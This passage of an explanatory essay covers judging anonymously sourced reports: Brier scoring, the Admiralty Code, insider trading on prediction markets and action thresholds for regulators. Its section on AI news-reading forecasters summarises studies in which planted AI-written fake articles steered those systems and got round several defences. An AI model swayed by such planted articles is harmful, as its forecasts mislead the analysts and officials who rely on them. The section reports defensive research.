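| Verdict | Claim true: a June filing dated the offer to 5 March. No purchase: Kestrel withdrew in April |

Analysts should copy the claim and the attribution phrase word for word, because people who look back on "early talks" after a deal has closed tend to remember a firmer story. The hardest figure to get honestly is how likely the claim seemed before the story appeared, because the story is often what draws attention to the company. A forecast from the previous day is best. Without one, a base rate or a market price from before the story is safer than trying to imagine what one would have estimated.

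Repeated stories need particular care. In a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts rate each piece of evidence against each possible explanation. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin found in 2020 that users of this method tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and that making the overlap more obvious made this worse. So a note that two stories share a source may not stop an analyst from counting both. It is safer to give a follow-up story its own row in the evidence table only if it adds a new fact.

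Verdicts should be "true", "false" or "unresolved". The *Journal*'s story about Shell and BP would still be unresolved, and marking it false because no deal followed would confuse the story's accuracy with the outcome. For borderline cases, it is worth asking two colleagues to judge separately. In a 2019 study by Marcoci and colleagues, trained raters applied American quality standards to intelligence reports. Individual ratings were unreliable, but the combined ratings of three or more people had good reliability. This supports the practice only indirectly, because the raters judged the quality of the analysis rather than its truth.

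### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

score = (*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores 1, and saying 50 percent always scores 0.25. The invented row gives four scores.

| Question | Before the story | After the story |
|---|---|---|
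| Had Kestrel made an offer? (Yes) | (0.25 − 1)² = 0.563 | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.160 |
| Did Kestrel buy Alderbrook? (No) | (0.08 − 0)² = 0.006 | (0.18 − 0)² = 0.032 |

Believing the report greatly improved the forecast of whether there was an offer and slightly worsened the forecast of a purchase. That doesn't make 18 percent a mistake, since events with an 18 percent chance usually don't happen. Only an average over many rows, taken separately for each question, can show whether an analyst changes forecasts too much in response to sourced reports.

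Analysts get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. An analyst who thinks a claim is 70 percent likely and says so has an expected score of 0.21. Saying 90 percent to sound decisive worsens it to 0.25, the same score as saying 50 percent.

A useful benchmark is the Brier score, where lower is better, from always quoting the base rate. A forecaster who gave every takeover rumour a 33 percent chance would average about 0.22. An analyst who scores 0.23 has therefore beaten the 0.25 earned by always saying 50 percent, but would have done better to ignore the details of the stories and quote the base rate. Over 25 rumours, luck alone would typically shift the average by about 0.03, so a good score in the first year is weak evidence of skill.

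### The Admiralty system and its record

Intelligence analysts also have to weigh reports from people they will never meet. During the Second World War, British naval intelligence developed a two-part grading system, often called the Admiralty Code, and NATO still uses a version of it. The system uses a letter to grade the source, mainly on past performance, and a number to grade the information.

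| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible; other sources confirm it |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Grading the source and the information separately is sound. Mark Felt lied freely about himself but was mostly right about the Watergate evidence, and a single grade would have hidden that. The system is harder to apply to a newspaper story. Readers cannot know the record of "a person familiar with the matter", so the source's grade should nearly always be F, meaning that reliability cannot be judged. Some readers may grade the newspaper instead, but that only tells them that the source exists, not whether the source is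 truthful. The top grade for information also requires confirmation from independent sources, which two stories from the same banker do not provide.

Professionals do not use the code very consistently. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) review several studies of this. In 1968, Baker and colleagues found that the people assigning grades mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, although they are supposed to judge the source and the information independently. In 1975, Samet asked US army captains to choose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, given reports with different grades, and separately to put a probability on each grade. In about a third of cases, a captain's choice did not fit his own probabilities, or the probabilities were tied. Nearly all the captains were inconsistent at least once.

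Kelly and colleagues then ran two experiments with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw a grade such as A5 or E1 with no report attached, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be, and how likely they were to use it. They gave most of these ratings twice so the researchers could measure their consistency. Both the letter and the number affected the ratings, and in most comparisons neither clearly outweighed the other. But when rating how trustworthy the information was, people relied more on the letter, which describes the source. The analysts responded much like the public, even though 62 percent of them said they knew the scales, compared with 13 percent of the public.

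It is less clear which grades cause the most trouble. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues reported in 2023 that analysts contradicted themselves more over mismatched grades, such as a reliable source with an improbable story. When Kelly's team rescored those data, from 57 participants, matched grades had the largest average error, at 0.30, compared with 0.23 for badly mismatched grades and 0.20 for those in between. But matched grades such as A1 attract ratings near 0 or 100, which the old scoring rule penalised too little and the new one penalises somewhat too much, so neither analysis settles the question.

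Some researchers would replace the letters and numbers with a probability. Brown and Shuford (1973), in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, argued that numbers are more precise than words, can be scored, and focus attention on events that somebody can later confirm. In 2019 Irwin and Mandel recommended that analysts estimate the probability that a piece of information is accurate and revise that estimate as more information arrives. Icard has proposed a grid that sorts sources into honest, imprecise and dishonest, and their claims into true, indeterminate and false.

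Probabilities would suit the log better than letters, because analysts cannot use "usually reliable" in Bayes' rule or a Brier score. Numerical ratings can still be inconsistent, though, as in Kelly's experiments, where ratings from 0 to 100 drifted. The researchers say the alternatives still need a direct comparison with the Admiralty Code, so replacing it remains a proposal.

### Using prediction markets

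A market price taken just before the story is published is a convenient "before" figure for the log, since later prices already reflect the report. Recording the price again an hour and a day after publication shows whether traders reversed their first reaction.

It isn't certain that prediction markets beat good analysts. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that a prediction market inside the US intelligence community was more accurate than conventional intelligence reports. The reports mostly lacked numerical probabilities, so five outside analysts estimated the probability each one implied, after giving their own forecasts on the same questions. Their own views could easily have influenced those estimates. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argued that the claim was premature.

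Thin markets also move sharply on very little money, as Polymarket's did during the OpenAI crisis of 2023. Earlier that year Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, hosted an even smaller market in which several traders knew the answer. On 20 May a user asked whether another prominent statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month, with similar questions for June and July. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, was then secretly collecting signatures for a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction. Traders with no evidence of any statement quickly pushed the price from 50 percent to 10. Purchases worth about $3 each were enough to make the price jump.

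Over the next few days, people who had seen or heard about the statement bought heavily. The Center asked the market's creator to delete it, because an early leak would have spoiled its press preparations. The creator sold his shares and asked Manifold to take the market down, but the site had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets, and his efforts to hide the market drew more attention to it. Some insiders filled the comments with jokes, which persuaded a few traders that the price was high only "for the memes". Several also agreed not to buy above 55 percent, so they could keep buying at a low price. The statement came out on 30 May with the signatures of Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei.

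A price near 50 percent made it look as if nobody knew the outcome, when some traders were close to certain. Recognizing that insiders were trading didn't guarantee a correct forecast either. One of the site's best forecasters was 95 percent sure that somebody had inside information, but was unsure of the date, bet against May and lost.

More recent cases involve real money. In October 2025 Polymarket's price for María Corina Machado to win the Nobel Peace Prize jumped from under 5 percent to around 70 percent in the hours before the announcement. In January 2026 a Polymarket account made more than $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before American forces seized him. When a price moves sharply without any news, forecasters should take seriously the possibility that an insider is trading, although a well-timed bet does not prove it.

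A rise in the share price shortly before a story appears does not confirm the story. The leaker could have bought shares, called a reporter, and then sold to people who believed the article. In that case, news stories that quote the price rise make the claim look better supported than it is.

American law forbids less trading on secret information than most people would expect. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction-market contracts on American exchanges, relies mainly on an anti-fraud provision called Rule 180.1. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that trading on secret information generally breaks this rule only if the trader obtained or used the information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. A banker who bets on a client's secret merger would probably break the rule. It is less clear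 that a bidder betting on its own plans would, since the secret belongs to the bidder.

Levin and colleagues treat trading by people who can influence the event as a separate risk. This risk is obvious in a control contest, where an MP could bet that a leader will fall and then sign the challenger's papers. Some platforms prohibit more than the CFTC's rule does, so analysts should read each market's rules before assuming that insiders are absent.

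The rules may soon change. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed a method for deciding which prediction-market contracts are in the public interest (PYMNTS, 2026, *CFTC Proposes New Rules For What’s Allowed on Prediction Markets*). By October it was seeking White House approval for two new rules on gambling and prediction markets (Mamudi, 2026, *CFTC proposes new rules to secure control over prediction markets*). The Securities and Exchange Commission is also watching for insider trading, and contracts on company earnings have raised questions about federal oversight (Stephanie, 2026, *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading*). Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). He may be right, but he runs one of the platforms. Haque (2026),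 in *Don’t mention the rules*, argues that the CFTC must redefine insider trading before it can regulate these markets effectively.

Forecasters have mixed interests in driving insiders out of the markets. Doing so would make the markets fairer, but prices would reflect less secret information and give less warning of a surprise.

### AI systems that read the news

Analysts increasingly use AI systems that search for news and produce a probability. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that these systems are easy to mislead. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested such forecasters on 500 questions whose answers were already known, using an archive of 17.4 million news articles. The researchers added articles written by an AI model to the archive and measured how far the forecasts moved. The forecasts moved further when there were more planted articles and when those articles matched the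 question more closely. Articles written by one company's model also misled a forecaster built on another company's model.

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) studied an attacker who knows only the forecasting question and publishes false news about it. The AI model could not check the fabrication but followed it anyway. Thorough searching made matters worse, since designs copied from two leading forecasting systems, which look for every related article, retrieved the fake in about 90 percent of runs.

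Defences gave only limited protection. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, a combination of them withstood four fake articles but failed against sixteen altered copies. It also discarded 39 percent of the genuine news and changed 29 percent of decisions when there was no attack. *The Corroboration Illusion* found easy ways around three other defences, including a list of approved publishers.

An approved list would do even less against a strategic leak, which normally appears in a respectable newspaper. Neither study tested genuine outlets repeating one insider's claim, but a system that moves further with each extra article seems likely to count the same claim several times, as a careless reader would. An analyst can check for this by running the forecast again without the story and its copies. If the probability drops from 70 to 30 percent, the forecast depends almost entirely on one unnamed person.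 This suggested check would reveal dependence on a story, but not whether the story was false.

### When a policymaker should act

Regulators and ministers often cannot wait for the later record. They can still match the size of the step to the strength of the evidence. If acting costs *C* whether or not the report is true, and prevents a loss of *B* if it is true, then acting is worthwhile when

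*p* > *C* / *B*

where *p* is the chance that the report is true. Suppose that ordering a company to preserve its messages costs $20,000, and that losing them would set an inquiry back by $1 million. The order is worth making if the report has more than a 2 percent chance of being true. Suspending the company's licence might cost $50 million and prevent $80 million of harm, which requires more than 62.5 percent. A sourced report that raises the chance from 5 to 15 percent would support the preservation order but come nowhere near justifying the suspension.

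Regulators acting on insider reports should take reversible steps first. A regulator can easily withdraw a request for records, but it can't give a company back the customers who left during a suspension. Publicity is also hard to reverse. If an official announces an inquiry into a rumoured merger, investors will take that as confirmation of the rumour, and the deal may collapse as a result. Early steps should therefore be private where the law allows it.

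The next step is to ask the parties on the record, with questions that are hard to evade. A company that stopped talking yesterday can truthfully answer "no" to "Are you in talks?" A better question is: "Since 1 January, has any director, employee or adviser discussed a merger with anyone acting for the other company? Give names and dates." Officials should put the same questions to each side separately, before either hears the other's answers, and state the penalty for a false reply. The risk of a penalty gives an answer some of the force of a binding denial.

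It also helps to decide in advance which evidence will trigger which response, because a dramatic story makes almost any response look reasonable. A regulator's plan might look like this:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| A sourced report from one camp | Ask privately for records to be kept, and send written questions |
| An evasive answer, or none by the deadline | Demand documents and prepare for the worst case |
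| A document, sworn statement or admission against interest | Open a formal inquiry or impose temporary restrictions |
| Findings that the accused party has had a chance to answer | Impose lasting penalties |

More stories from the same camp should not move a case down the table, because an insider could then trigger an inquiry by calling a few more reporters. Temporary measures should expire on a fixed date unless somebody justifies renewing them. Officials will sometimes need to depart from the plan in an emergency, but they should record their reasons first.

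These proposed rules rest on argument rather than trials. A regulator could test them cheaply by having officials apply them to old cases, using only the stories available at the time, and comparing their choices with what the records later showed.

### Whether caution protects incumbents

A serious objection to these practices is that they favour whoever is already in charge. A chief executive can deny everything through a press office, while an employee who knows the truth may lose their career if named. If analysts discount unnamed sources, they will accept the denial by default, and future whistleblowers will conclude there is no point in talking.

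The objection holds for crude versions of the practice, such as ignoring all anonymous sources. Analysts who did that would have dismissed Newcomer's report that some OpenAI directors could not believe what Altman told them, which testimony later supported. But analysts use the log to record who gains from being believed, not who is named, so an incumbent's routine denial is also little reason to change a forecast. An employee with nothing to gain who supplies a date, a document title and the names of others present gives them a much better reason to change it.

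Careful readers will still discount some truthful whistleblowers, who may hold a grudge, belong to the losing faction or know only part of the story. Action should therefore not depend on believing the source. If the possible harm is large, a 5 percent chance that the claim is true is enough to justify preserving records and offering the source a protected way to talk to investigators. An investigator who knows the source's identity can also check far more than a newspaper reader can.

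Analysts can use the log to check whether they lean towards incumbents, by comparing their Brier scores for accusations with those for official denials. But this comparison will be somewhat biased. Merger filings appear within months, while the records that would vindicate a whistleblower usually belong to the accused organisation, so many true accusations will stay marked "unresolved" for years. Analysts should report how many accusations are unresolved and should not count them as false.
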